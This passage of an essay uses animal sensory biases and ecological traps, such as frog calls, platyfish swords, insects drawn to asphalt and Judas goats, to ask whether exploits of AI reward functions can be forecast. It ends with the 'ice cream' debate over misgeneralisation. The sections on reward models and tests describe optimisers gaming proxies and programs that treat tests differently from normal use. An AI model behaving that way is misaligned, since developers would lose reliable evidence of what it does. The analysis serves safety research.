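Sensory ecologists, who study how animals' senses fit their surroundings, take a more direct approach: they find out how the receiver works and then ask which signals would affect it most. Endler's theory of sensory drive describes how senses and signals shape each other's evolution. Suppose a population of fish moves into murkier water. Their eyes evolve to find food and detect predators in the new light. This makes some male colours more conspicuous to females, so males with those colours mate more often. Males then do best to court where their colours show up well,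 which changes the light in which the fish use their eyes, and the cycle continues.

The theory aims to make more specific predictions than other accounts of mate choice. If females choose males for their good genes, for instance, one can predict that healthy males will be brighter or louder, but not that they will be blue and green rather than red. Endler and Basolo argue that one can predict such details from the physics of the habitat and the workings of the senses.

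Endler and Basolo also classify models of receiver bias. Pre-existing bias is the broadest and covers any bias in the senses or brain that favours a trait before the trait appears. Sensory exploitation is a narrower model in which males modify a signal to stimulate the senses more strongly. A sensory trap uses a response that evolved for another purpose. Hidden-preference models focus on by-products of how a recognition system codes signals, while models of receiver psychology cover processes such as learning and habituation. Endler and Basolo regard these as differences of emphasis, and several models can apply to the same animal.

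The origin of a bias matters more for prediction. Female fiddler crabs of the species *Uca beebei* look for mates on open mud, where predators can catch them, and they tend to head for upright objects to hide behind. Some males build a mud pillar at the entrance to their burrow, which attracts females. An observer who knew how the crabs hide could have predicted that upright objects near a burrow would attract females. If a bias is only a by-product of how the brain develops, there is no such clue, so an investigator can find it only by testing the animal with many different signals.

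Basolo has proposed strict criteria for concluding that a trait evolved through a pre-existing bias. The species must have the trait, prefer it and use it in choosing mates. Its ancestors must already have had the preference but lacked the trait, or had only a primitive form of it. Finally, a bias in the sensory system or brain must accurately and specifically predict the direction of the preference. This last criterion is nearly what a forecaster would want. The best-known cases do not clearly meet all the criteria.

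### Adding chucks to frog calls

A male túngara frog attracts females with a whine that falls from about 900 to 400 hertz in less than half a second. He may follow it with one or more "chucks", each lasting about 30 milliseconds. Ryan (2023) reports in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind* that the whine alone attracts females, but a single chuck makes the call five times as attractive.

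In 1990 Michael Ryan and colleagues tried to explain why females prefer lower-pitched chucks. They recorded 54 males, measured how sensitive the frogs' ears were to different frequencies, and simulated how strongly each call would stimulate the ear. The ear's high-frequency organ responds best at about 2,130 hertz, while the strongest high frequencies in the call are typically at about 2,550, so a somewhat lower chuck is a better match. In *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, an interview with Sridhar (2017), Ryan recalls that he had earlier proposed another neural explanation, which his behavioural tests showed to be wrong. The measurements of the ear explained a preference that biologists already knew about, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

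A better test of prediction uses females of a related species whose males never make chucks. Ryan and Stanley Rand added three túngara chucks to the call of one such species, *Engystomops coloradorum*, and found that its females preferred the altered call. They concluded that the preference had existed in a common ancestor and that túngara males had later evolved chucks that exploited it.

Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, repeated the test with one chuck instead of three, in this species and two others. Each female began under a funnel in the middle of a dark chamber, with a speaker 80 centimetres away on either side. One speaker played a male's ordinary call and the other the same call with a chuck added. After three minutes Ron lifted the funnel, and counted a choice when the female came within 10 centimetres of a speaker. The females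 could clearly use the set-up, since 82 of 87 chose their own species' call over white noise. Ron combined the results with those of earlier experiments on other populations:

| Species or population | Do males make chucks? | Females choosing the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog (*E. pustulosus*) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 (86%) |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 (68%) |
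| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| *E.* sp. D (unnamed species) | No | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Among the six populations whose males make no chucks, females in three chose the call with a chuck more often and females in three chose it less often, about what chance would produce. Only *E. randi* differed significantly from chance, and its females preferred the call without a chuck. With about 20 females in each test, a weak preference could easily have gone unnoticed. But a fivefold preference, like that of túngara females, would have led about 17 of the 20 *E. coloradorum* females to choose the chuck, and only 11 did.

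The number of chucks may explain why the two experiments gave different results. Adding one chuck to the *E. coloradorum* call increases its energy by 29 per cent, while adding three nearly doubles it. Ron suggests that the females in the earlier experiment were responding to energy, since frogs generally prefer more energetic calls. If so, their choice was an ordinary open-ended response to a louder or longer sound, which a forecaster could have predicted without knowing anything about chucks.

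Ron also reconstructed the frogs' family tree and concluded that their common ancestor had no preference for chucks. In this account, the preference and the chuck evolved together. But Ron had preference data for only about half of the *Engystomops* species. When Ron assigned preferences at random to the untested species, the ancestor's preference became uncertain in all 20 trials.

In the interview, Ryan maintains that the main findings of 1990 still hold. He cites a review he wrote with Molly Cummings that found a couple of hundred studies supporting receiver biases in general. Those studies can't settle what happened in this group of frogs, and a count of successes leaves out failures like those in Ron's table.

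The dispute about ancestry matters less for forecasting than for evolutionary history, because whether a male who made chucks would do well today depends only on how today's females respond. Ron's results are a more serious problem, because they show that measurements of the ear don't reliably predict that response. Most of the species without chucks already put more energy into the high frequencies than the túngara frog's chuck call does. Females of *E. randi* rejected the chuck even though it should have stimulated their ears more.

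Studies of the brain have not resolved this. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports a search for brain regions where the call with chucks increases the activity of a particular gene more than the plain whine does. None of the 11 regions that responded to the species' calls showed a difference, possibly because half an hour of continuous calling had already pushed the gene's activity to its maximum. An artificial chuck containing only low frequencies can also make a call more attractive, which would be surprising if the effect depended on the high-frequency organ. For now, testing frogs with a sound is a more reliable way to learn whether they will choose it than predicting their choice in advance.

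Behavioural tests can also help show how severe exploitation will be. Female túngara frogs prefer calls with more chucks, but they compare the numbers by ratio. Two chucks against one is a ratio of 2, while six against five is only 1.2, so each extra chuck adds less advantage. In experiments that Ryan describes, the ratio explained 84 per cent of the variation in the strength of females' preferences, and the absolute difference only 12 per cent. Frog-eating bats are also about five times more attracted to calls with chucks, and they compare chucks in nearly the same way. A forecaster who knew this could predict that males would add chucks up to a point, and that each one would attract females less while the danger from bats remained.

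### Artificial swords on platyfish

The other standard case comes from *Xiphophorus*, a genus of freshwater fish that includes swordtails and platies. Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension of the lower tail fin, which male platies lack. In 1990 Basolo gave female platies a choice between ordinary males of their own species and males with artificial swords. The females spent more time with the sworded males. If the platies had never had swords, their preference must have come before the trait, as a pre-existing bias requires.

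Later family trees made that assumption doubtful. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* traces the sword to the ancestors of the whole genus. *The Genetic Basis Underpinning Sexually Selected Traits across Different Animal Lineages* reports the same view and adds that platies lost the sword several times independently. Female platies' preference for swords could be left over from ancestors whose males had them. But Basolo also found the preference in *Priapella*, a related genus without swords, which suggests the preference may be older than the sword after all.

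The preference for swords doesn't extend to every relative. In *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, Basolo (2002) tested *Heterandria bimaculata*, whose males also lack swords. The females preferred males without swords, and sword length made no difference. A prediction based on Basolo's four earlier results, which all favoured the sword, would have been wrong.

Males may stop exploiting a preference even if it has been measured accurately. *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* uses whole genomes to place a small, swordless species, *X. continens*, among the northern swordtails, which confirms another loss of the sword. Ornaments harm males in ways they don't harm females, for example by attracting predators, so a trait can disappear while the preference for it remains.

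### Receivers that evolve back

Selection begins to act on a receiver's bias once signallers exploit it in ways that harm the receiver. How quickly the bias disappears depends on how severe the harm is and whether the receiver can recognise the exploitation.

In *Parasites and Supernormal Manipulation* (2001), Øistein Holen and colleagues analysed this problem for parasites. A common cuckoo chick grows up alone in another bird's nest and needs as much food as a whole brood of the host's own young. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* explains that the chick has evolved begging calls that imitate such a brood. A more exaggerated signal may bring more food, but it also makes the parasite easier to identify. In Holen and colleagues' model, hosts keep accepting parasites only if the signal stays below a threshold, which is lower where parasites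 are more common.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose parasites occupy 100 of 10,000 nests and all beg so intensely that only 0.5 per cent of genuine broods match them. If hosts rejected every brood that begged this intensely, they would avoid raising 100 parasites but lose about 50 genuine broods. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, selection favours rejection. If the parasites begged less intensely, at a level that 5 per cent of genuine broods reach, rejection would lose 495 genuine broods, so selection would favour acceptance. And if parasites occupied only 10 nests, hosts would do better to accept even the most intense begging.

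Supernormal manipulation is therefore stable only while it is rare enough. A biologist who measured how strongly hosts respond to exaggerated begging, but not how common the parasites were, could identify the weakness and still misjudge how long it would last. The same signal can also fail with a different receiver, as in the begging-call study, where supernormal calls reduced parental care in an uncommon host.

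Learning can make receivers harder to exploit. In a model by Xu, Servedio and colleagues (*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, 2023), learning leads hosts to accept a narrower range of eggs and parasites to evolve eggs that more closely resemble the hosts' own. Once hosts become strict enough, close imitation is the parasites' best strategy, so a forecast that they will exaggerate could have the direction wrong.

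A receiver that loses one weakness can still be exploited through others. In the 1990s biologists also ran simulations in which neural-network receivers and the signals aimed at them evolved against each other. Each exploited bias was short-lived, but new ones kept arising. The example with ten unfamiliar extras suggests why. A receiver that evolves to ignore one attractive extra still has nine untested weights, and in a real network that change may also alter its responses to other signals.

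How long a forecast stays valid depends on how specific it is. A forecast that a receiver has some exploitable sensitivity can remain true for as long as the contest lasts, but a forecast of a particular exploit may fail as soon as the receiver adapts to it. An unexploited bias can last much longer because no exploiter creates selection against it. This may be why some female platies still prefer swords, which males of their own species lack.

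If a developer measures a weakness in a fixed reward function before training, it will still be there during training. But measurements of a learned reward model may not hold after the developer retrains it to remove an exploit. The developer would need to repeat the tests, including those that the old model passed.

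## Cues that tracked the target only in the old environment

Sea turtles that hatch at night find the sea by following the light from the open horizon. If buildings behind the beach are lit, hatchlings may head inland instead, where they are unlikely to survive. They respond to light as their ancestors did, but light no longer shows where the sea is.

In *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002), Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman coined the term evolutionary trap for cases in which a formerly reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice. Biologists call the trap an ecological trap when the choice is about where to live.

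Open-ended responses and untested sensitivities matter when an evaluator encounters a stimulus unlike any that shaped it. In a trap, the stimulus may be ordinary, but the cue tracked the target only under certain conditions, and one of those conditions has ended. A forecaster therefore has to study the conditions as well as the evaluator.

### How a cue and its target come apart

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, describe three routes into a trap:

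- The cue becomes stronger while the quality behind it stays the same. Managers plant shrubs in a poor habitat, and a species that judges habitat by its shrubs now overrates the place.
- The quality falls while the cue stays the same. Foresters spray a wood with insecticide, and a bird that settles wherever the leaves are green finds few insects there.
- Both happen together. The spray also makes the leaves glisten, so the poisoned wood looks better than an untouched one.

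Robertson and Hutto call it an equal-preference trap when the bad option becomes as attractive as the good one, and a severe trap when the bad option becomes more attractive.

A fall in habitat quality can create a trap without any exaggerated cue. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, describe a project that planted trees in a previously treeless part of the Negev Desert. Shrikes used the trees as perches to hunt a critically endangered lizard, whose choice of habitat has nothing to do with trees. An investigator could have plotted the lizard's response to every feature it attends to, found no open-ended response, and still missed the trap. Knowing that the lizard's habitat had been safe partly because it had no perches would have helped to predict it.

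Few claims of ecological traps are well supported. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that reported a trap or that other authors cited as showing one. They looked for evidence that the animals liked the worse habitat at least as much as the better one, and that they survived or bred less well there. Only eight papers measured preference properly. Five met all the criteria, and three of those had replicated their results. Many researchers had measured preference by counting animals, but animals may crowd into a poor habitat because stronger rivals keep them out of a better one.

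One of the five concerned the chestnut-collared longspur, a grassland bird. Males arrived in native and non-native grassland at about the same time, which suggests they found both equally attractive, but nests in the non-native grass did worse. This again looks like a trap without an exaggerated cue, though the study was unreplicated.

### The threshold that an animal keeps

Signal detection theory describes how to act on ambiguous evidence, and it can explain how a sound decision rule becomes harmful. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use it to predict how animals will react to species they have never met. Their main assumption is that animals at first keep the rule that suited the old environment.

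Suppose an animal meets food items one at a time. Each is good or bad, but the animal perceives only a cue x, such as a smell, which good and bad items produce with different frequencies. Eating a good item brings a benefit b, eating a bad one costs c, and leaving an item alone brings nothing. If a share p of all items is bad, the animal should eat when

P(x | good) / P(x | bad) > p·c / ((1 − p)·b).

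The left side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often good and bad items produce that cue. The right side is the threshold the ratio has to exceed, which depends on how common and how harmful the bad items are.

Suppose 90 per cent of items are good and 10 per cent are bad, and the animal gains 1 by eating a good item and loses 3 by eating a bad one. The threshold is then (0.1 × 3) / (0.9 × 1), or about 0.33. The animal should eat even an item whose cue is twice as typical of bad items as of good ones, because bad items are rare. If 60 per cent of items then become bad, the right threshold rises to (0.6 × 3) / (0.4 × 1) = 4.5. The animal should now eat only items whose cue is at least 4.5 times as typical of good items as of bad ones, but it keeps the threshold of 0.33.

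To put a price on this, let the cue follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for good items and on 0 for bad ones. The average gain per item is then:

| Threshold | When 10% of items are bad | When 60% of items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The old rule was the best available, but it now does harm on average because the proportion of good to bad items has changed. Items of each kind look the same as before.

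The damage is greater if the new bad items look exactly like good ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every item, so the cue carries no information. An animal with the old threshold still eats 94 per cent of what it meets and loses 1.32 per item on average. The best threshold makes it refuse everything, so it neither gains nor loses.

Trimmer and colleagues found something similar for the opposite mistake, in which prey flee from harmless newcomers such as ecotourists. (Their formula inverts the ratio because the prey are deciding whether to run.) In their model, predators are present 10 per cent of the time. When a harmless species that looks like a predator is present 22.5 per cent of the time, the prey's reproductive success falls by about 75 per cent. The newcomers kill nothing, but fleeing from them uses energy, and the hungrier prey then have to feed even when there are signs of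 a real predator. After the prey evolve the best thresholds for fleeing in the new conditions, the loss still exceeds 60 per cent. Being able to tell the two species apart would help the prey far more than a better threshold.

*Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) extends the analysis to animals that can ignore something as well as approach or avoid it. This third option helps to distinguish severe traps, in which an animal seeks out something harmful, from moderate ones, in which it ignores the harmful thing and runs into it only by chance.

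Together, these and related models predict which animals will make mistakes and how much they will suffer:

- Animals should approach too readily if bad items used to be rare or mild. If mistakes used to be deadly and caution was cheap, they should react well to new dangers. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* makes this prediction for prey, and adds that prey which evolved among many kinds of predator should cope better with a new one.
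- Mistakes should be more common the more closely a harmful item resembles a familiar good one, or a harmless item a familiar danger.
- Prey that used to tell safe from dangerous animals easily can suffer especially badly from a harmless lookalike, according to Trimmer and colleagues. Doing well in the old environment is no protection.
- Hungry animals should take more risks. Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades, in *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, similarly list an individual's acceptance threshold, along with the amount of plastic around, among three main factors that may lead animals to swallow plastic.
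- Animals that check several cues should be harder to trap, because all the cues have to mislead at once. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, suggest this.
- Populations should suffer most where traps make up much of the habitat, attract strongly, and greatly reduce survival or breeding. Hale and colleagues found this pattern across 2,688 simulated landscapes.

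These predictions are falsifiable, which is a strength, but most of their support so far comes from models. Trimmer and colleagues themselves complain that biologists typically explain differences in animals' responses to novel organisms after the fact.

Observers can also infer only so much from behaviour in the old environment. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) considers animals that contest a resource worth 1 and lose 2 if defeated in a fight. At equilibrium, they act aggressively half the time and gain 0.25 per contest on average. This could happen because half the animals are always aggressive, because every animal chooses at random, or because every animal adjusts its aggression to the value of the resource.

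If the value then falls to 0.5, animals that are always aggressive lose 0.125 per contest, those that choose at random break even, and those that adjust gain about 0.19. Before the change, an observer could have recorded the same average behaviour in all three populations. As with Phelps and Ryan's simulated frogs, the observer can't infer the mechanism from past responses, and here how badly the animals do after the change depends on that mechanism.

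### Insects that mistake roads for water

Sunlight reflected off water is horizontally polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction. Aquatic insects use this light to find water, and for most of history almost nothing else on land produced it strongly. Natural water bodies polarise about 30 to 80 per cent of the light they reflect. Asphalt, dark glass and solar panels are smooth and dark, and often polarise 95 per cent or more. Mayflies and other insects lay eggs on these surfaces, and the eggs dry out.

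Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, measured how flies respond to surfaces that polarise light to different degrees. They painted trays white, black and three shades of grey and filled them with salad oil, which gave five trays that polarised 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 per cent of reflected light. At each of five tributaries of the Hudson River, they set out a row of all five trays at 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank. They trapped flies for two hours around sunset on three evenings, and moved the trays every 20 minutes so that position could not explain the results.

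Robertson and colleagues caught 6,720 flies. Seven families were common enough to analyse, and in all seven the catch tended to rise with polarisation and was highest above the natural range. But at 10 metres from the river, two families, biting midges and long-legged flies, preferred the 87 per cent tray to the 99 per cent one. The trays that polarised more light were also darker, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two properties. The researchers think it unlikely that the flies were merely avoiding white, because bright light attracts some aquatic insects.

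The trap exists because polarised light no longer implies water. It is severe because these flies respond more strongly as polarisation increases, at least up to 87 per cent, so artificial surfaces can attract more of them than a river does. But the 51 per cent tray, which was no more polarised than a natural pond, also caught flies. If asphalt reflected light exactly as water does, insects would presumably still lay eggs on it, only less often.

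Someone could have predicted this trap from the insects' sensory system, but nobody seems to have done so. Schwind had published work on aquatic insects and polarised light by 1985, and anyone who knew of it and measured the light coming off a road could have forecast that insects would land there. "Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?" (Kriska and colleagues, 1998) explained something people had already seen. Robertson and colleagues count more than 50 known ecological traps, and say that people created every one by accident and identified it only afterwards.

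Their own experiment is closer to a prediction. It gives response curves for seven families, which a planner can compare with the polarisation of a proposed surface before it is built. They recommend using such curves to predict traps in general. The method would have worked for roads but not for the lizard in the Negev, because a response curve shows how attractive an option is, not whether it is good for the animal.

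Attempts to remove a trap also test the explanation for it. Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, report that adding a white grid to solar panels stopped them from attracting aquatic insects. They also describe an Australian jewel beetle whose males tried to mate with brown beer bottles, which had bumps around the base that resembled a female's surface. When the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males went back to females. Size and texture weren't enough to attract the males, because they ignored green bottles. A forecaster who knew only that males like large females would have overestimated how many kinds of bottle attracted them.

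### Traps that people build on purpose

Pest controllers who set a trap must predict which cue the animal will follow and why that will harm it, and the result shows whether they were right. Deliberate traps are therefore the strongest test of whether knowing an animal's cues lets people predict such harm.

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing review many cases in which wildlife managers exploited animals' cues to control them. The largest success removed more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters on the ground killed 84 per cent of the goats, and hunters in aircraft killed another 15 per cent. The last 1 per cent were very hard to find, and earlier campaigns had failed at this stage, so the managers fitted captured females with radio collars and released them. Goats seek company, so each of these "Judas goats" joined a hidden group, and hunters followed the signal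 and shot the rest. Later the managers sterilised some of the females and used hormones to keep them in heat, which attracted the wariest males, and no feral goats remained.

The first Judas goats looked and smelled like any other goat. Joining one had been a sensible choice until hunters began to track it, so the managers had made joining dangerous without changing the cue, the goat's look and smell. The hormones then made the cue stronger as well. At both stages, the managers correctly predicted which fatal choice the goats would make.

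Other builders measured the animal's response before they chose a trap. To protect maize from moths whose larvae bore into the stems, Khan and colleagues identified the plant chemicals that attract the moths. They then looked for plants that give off many of these chemicals but are poor food for the larvae. These plants draw moths away from the crop when they are grown around a field. Cane toad tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species when they detect a toxin in the eggs, and adding large amounts of the toxin to ponds makes them eat far more eggs. Managers have also coated cormorant eggs with oil, which stops the eggs from developing, and the parents keep caring for them.

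These successes show that someone who knows which cue an animal uses, and what made it reliable, can forecast whether an exploit exists and what direction and form it will take. They don't show how often such forecasts fail. Robertson and colleagues recommend the method but don't report how many deliberate traps caught nothing. People who build traps can also test several designs and use the best, which someone forecasting accidental ones can't do.

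The failures are easier to find among projects meant to help animals. Ecological restoration is the third most common human cause of accidental traps. Restorers improved the gravel below dams, and salmon came to spawn there, but the dams restricted the flow late in the season and more of the young died. Songbirds favour large or closely spaced nest boxes but raise fewer young in them. The restorers correctly expected the animals to come, but overlooked another condition that the animals' success depended on.

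A trap can also catch the wrong species, as when insecticides meant for pests poison honeybees. Correctly predicting what an animal will prefer is of little use if the animal never encounters the trap. On Guam, managers put out dead mice containing a drug that kills brown tree snakes, and later dropped the mice from helicopters to reach snakes that spend more time in the treetops.

Robertson and colleagues also compared the harm done by 32 accidental traps from 27 papers. On average, a trap reduced survival or reproduction by 1.3 standard deviations, and the harm was greatest where only the cue had changed. They also conclude that stronger preferences lead to worse outcomes, but this seems overstated because the uncertainty ranges for severe and equal-preference traps overlap. Since every case in the sample was already a trap, the comparison helps to forecast severity but can't show which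 changes create traps.

### When animals can learn their way out

Almost all animals can learn, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* argues that many traps are hard to unlearn. To unlearn one, an animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and connect that outcome with its choice, and a trap can interrupt this sequence at any point.

An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, or use what it learns from a choice it makes only once. It may also be gone before the outcome is clear. A frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves will not find out if the pond dries up. Sometimes the immediate outcome reinforces the wrong choice. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are an easy meal for the adults but poor food for their chicks.

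An animal that wrongly approaches something harmful should also unlearn its error more easily than one that wrongly avoids something good, provided that it survives. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* models a fox that decides whether to dig into burrows, which may hold a rabbit or a badger. A fox that is too hopeful digs, meets badgers and soon changes its mind. A fox that is too fearful stops digging and learns much less, so its mistake lasts longer.

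Evolution can correct mismatches that learning can't, but it is slow. Red-legged frogs took about 70 years to evolve avoidance of introduced bullfrogs. One North American butterfly laid its eggs on garlic mustard, an invasive plant on which its larvae did badly. Where the plant was common, the larvae came to do better on it, so the same cue became a better guide again.

To predict how long an exploit will last, a forecaster should ask whether, and how soon, its harm will reach someone who can correct the evaluator. For a fixed reward function, that person is the developer. If the harm appears only after release, or only to users who don't report it, the developer may correct the function late or never.

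### Listing the conditions

To apply this before an exploit appears, list the conditions under which the proxy and the target went together, then ask which of them the optimiser or the deployment setting can break. For two very different proxies, part of the list might look like this:

| Proxy | Condition that linked it to the target | What could break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised light, as a sign of a place to lay eggs | Few other surfaces are smooth and dark | Roads, glass, solar panels |
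| | The water lasts until the young mature | Drought or drainage |
| Passing a set of tests, as a sign of a working program | The program does not treat tests differently from normal use | An optimiser that rewards passing by any means |
| | The tests resemble what users do | Release to a new group of users |

Every proxy depends on some conditions to track its target, so a condition is a warning sign only if something can break it while the score stays high. If the break also lowers the score, the evaluator will notice the problem. A strong correlation between proxy and target in past data doesn't show that the proxy will keep tracking the target, because people collected the data while the conditions still held.

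The existence of an exploit, though not its timing, is easier to forecast when the optimiser itself can break the condition that made the cue track the target. Roads spread whether or not they fool mayflies, whereas an optimiser that finds a breakable condition will keep breaking it. Changes in the deployment setting often have a known date, which is one of the few features of a proxy that help predict when exploitation will begin. For example, someone who knew when a dam would restrict its flow could have forecast when the young salmon would start to die.

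The method's list of conditions may be incomplete, and it is most likely to omit those that have never varied. No amount of data on lizards in a treeless desert would have shown that their safety depended on the absence of trees.

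## Human appetites and whether their exploits could have been foreseen

People who disagree about whether anyone can foresee what an AI system will want often argue over the example of ice cream. Natural selection gave humans a liking for sugar, fat and salt, which helped their ancestors survive. Humans now make ice cream and eat it even when they don't need the energy. They also make sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Could someone who studied early humans closely have predicted this?

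Whether an observer could have foreseen how human appetites would be exploited depends on what the observer knows. An observer who knows only the target, survival and reproduction, can forecast very different things from one who also knows the evaluator, here the taste receptors and the brain circuits that reward eating. People who debate the question often switch between these two observers.

### The argument from ice cream

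Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about why they expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. It runs roughly as follows:

- Natural selection favoured whatever spread an individual's genes.
- It didn't make people want to spread their genes. It gave them simpler drives, such as a hunger for energy-rich food, which led to much the same behaviour in the conditions of the time.
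- Technology then gave people options that satisfy those drives without helping to spread genes.
- Very different options would satisfy the same drives, so an observer who knew what selection favoured could not have said which ones people would choose.
- Training shapes an AI's behaviour in a similarly blind way, so the system may acquire drives that merely happened to produce good behaviour during training.
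- Developers therefore cannot foresee what the system will pursue once it has options that it lacked in training.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could invent Oreos and Doritos. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) adds sex with contraception to the tastes that the book argues would have been very hard to predict.

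The book illustrates the point with aliens who study human evolution. As the blog post *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) retells it, the aliens work out that humans crave fat, sugar and salt. They would then predict that humans like something fatty, sweet and salty. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does.

These aliens know the selection target and have also worked out which nutrients people crave. That partial knowledge of the evaluator lets them predict the right general kind of food, but they get its specific form wrong. The illustration therefore supports only the claim that a list of cravings doesn't tell you which food will satisfy them best, which is narrower than the claim the argument makes.

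Rejecting the ice cream analogy also doesn't answer the rest of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares add that odd links between training and preferences are hard to spot and patch, and that some will appear only after a system has learned a great deal or built other AIs.

### Bear fat with honey and salt

An earlier version of the example was simpler. In a podcast interview quoted in Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Yudkowsky said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. This is wrong. Ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, so equal parts of honey and pure animal fat contain 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. In the comments on *And it was surprisingly good*, a repost of the bear fat article, a critic describes having raised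 this with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky now uses the honeyed fat as the aliens' mistaken forecast.

The revised argument is harder to explain but arguably better. Honeyed fat contains more sugar and fat than ice cream, yet people buy ice cream, partly because of properties such as coldness that have no obvious connection with the food our ancestors ate.

In the post's taste test, about ten people at a gathering of bloggers tried rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Six of them filled in a survey, and their ratings averaged 8.5 for both the bear fat and ice cream. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one liked them equally. This is weak evidence, since the tasters were volunteers and rated ice cream from memory, but it makes the aliens' prediction look more reasonable.

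Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets don't sell bear fat with honey and salt. Other readers thought this was easy to explain, because bears are dangerous and expensive to farm, while domesticated herbivores supply cream and plants supply cheap sugar. An alien who asked what humans could mass-produce would have ruled out bear fat at once. But the difficulty of farming bears can't be the whole explanation, because beef tallow with honey and salt would be easy to make and isn't a popular treat either.

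If practical constraints were the whole explanation, people who liked honeyed fat best would switch to it as technology removed those constraints, and the aliens' forecast would become more accurate as humans became more powerful. That would be a different problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires the forecast to become less accurate.

But all these explanations came after the fact. One reader asked whether anyone could make an equally good prediction about another product of evolution they didn't already know about. The person who had called ice cream fairly easy to predict replied that this was the wrong test and offered no prediction.

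Many people find melted ice cream far too sweet, which suggests that liking for sweetness peaks and then falls, and that freezing helps by dulling the taste. The aliens seem to have assumed instead that more sugar and more fat are always better. They knew what the evaluator responds to but had not measured how the response changes with the amount. They could have found the peak by giving people drinks of increasing sweetness.

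### A designer who knows the drives

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, imagines an observer who knows much more, a clever but not omniscient demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago to be good at spreading their genes. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.) Ev gave humans a brain that learns during life and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a reward triggered by a sweetness detector on the tongue. She tested the design in Africa at that time, then left and returned in 2025.

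Byrnes thinks modern humans would surprise Ev, even though she built the evaluator herself. Some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Some dislike the hunger drive she gave them and take a drug to weaken it. Others satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

Byrnes also finds that ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more strongly and directly than what came before them. Ev could have used this pattern to predict the direction of such exploits, but she would have needed to know the drives. She even had early examples, since some psychoactive drugs and methods of contraception already existed in her test environment.

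Byrnes raises the objection that Ev is "pretty stupid", that many of the surprises were readily predictable, and that AI developers can do better. He hopes they can, but gives two reasons for doubt. Some developers will reason poorly about the consequences of the drives they install, as he believes the AI researcher Yann LeCun already does. Hindsight also makes surprises look easier to predict than they were, especially when a system can invent technologies that create options nobody had considered.

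The first reason concerns whether people will make the forecast, and they might be able to even if they don't. The second is more serious, but it counts mainly against forecasting the specific form an exploit will take. Ev could hardly have described fentanyl in advance, but she could have asked what people would do if they found a way to trigger her reward signal without doing what it was meant to reward.

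### Whether evolution resembles training

Pope objects to the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a person's learning process and reward circuits, but it has almost no direct influence on what the person learns to value. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, acts directly on what the system learns. Evolution also could not have made ancestral humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values before its training ends.

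According to Pope, people eat ice cream because selection favoured reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When a modern person eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. Companies can make money from foods that have this effect, so they create more of them.

On this account, ancestral and modern people went through two separate training runs. Ancestral people received reward for eating gazelle and learned to like it, while modern people receive reward for eating ice cream and learn to like that. The modern taste for ice cream is therefore not a surprising result of training on gazelle meat. Pope concludes "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", but admits that this may be difficult when developers don't know the exact shape of a learned reward function.

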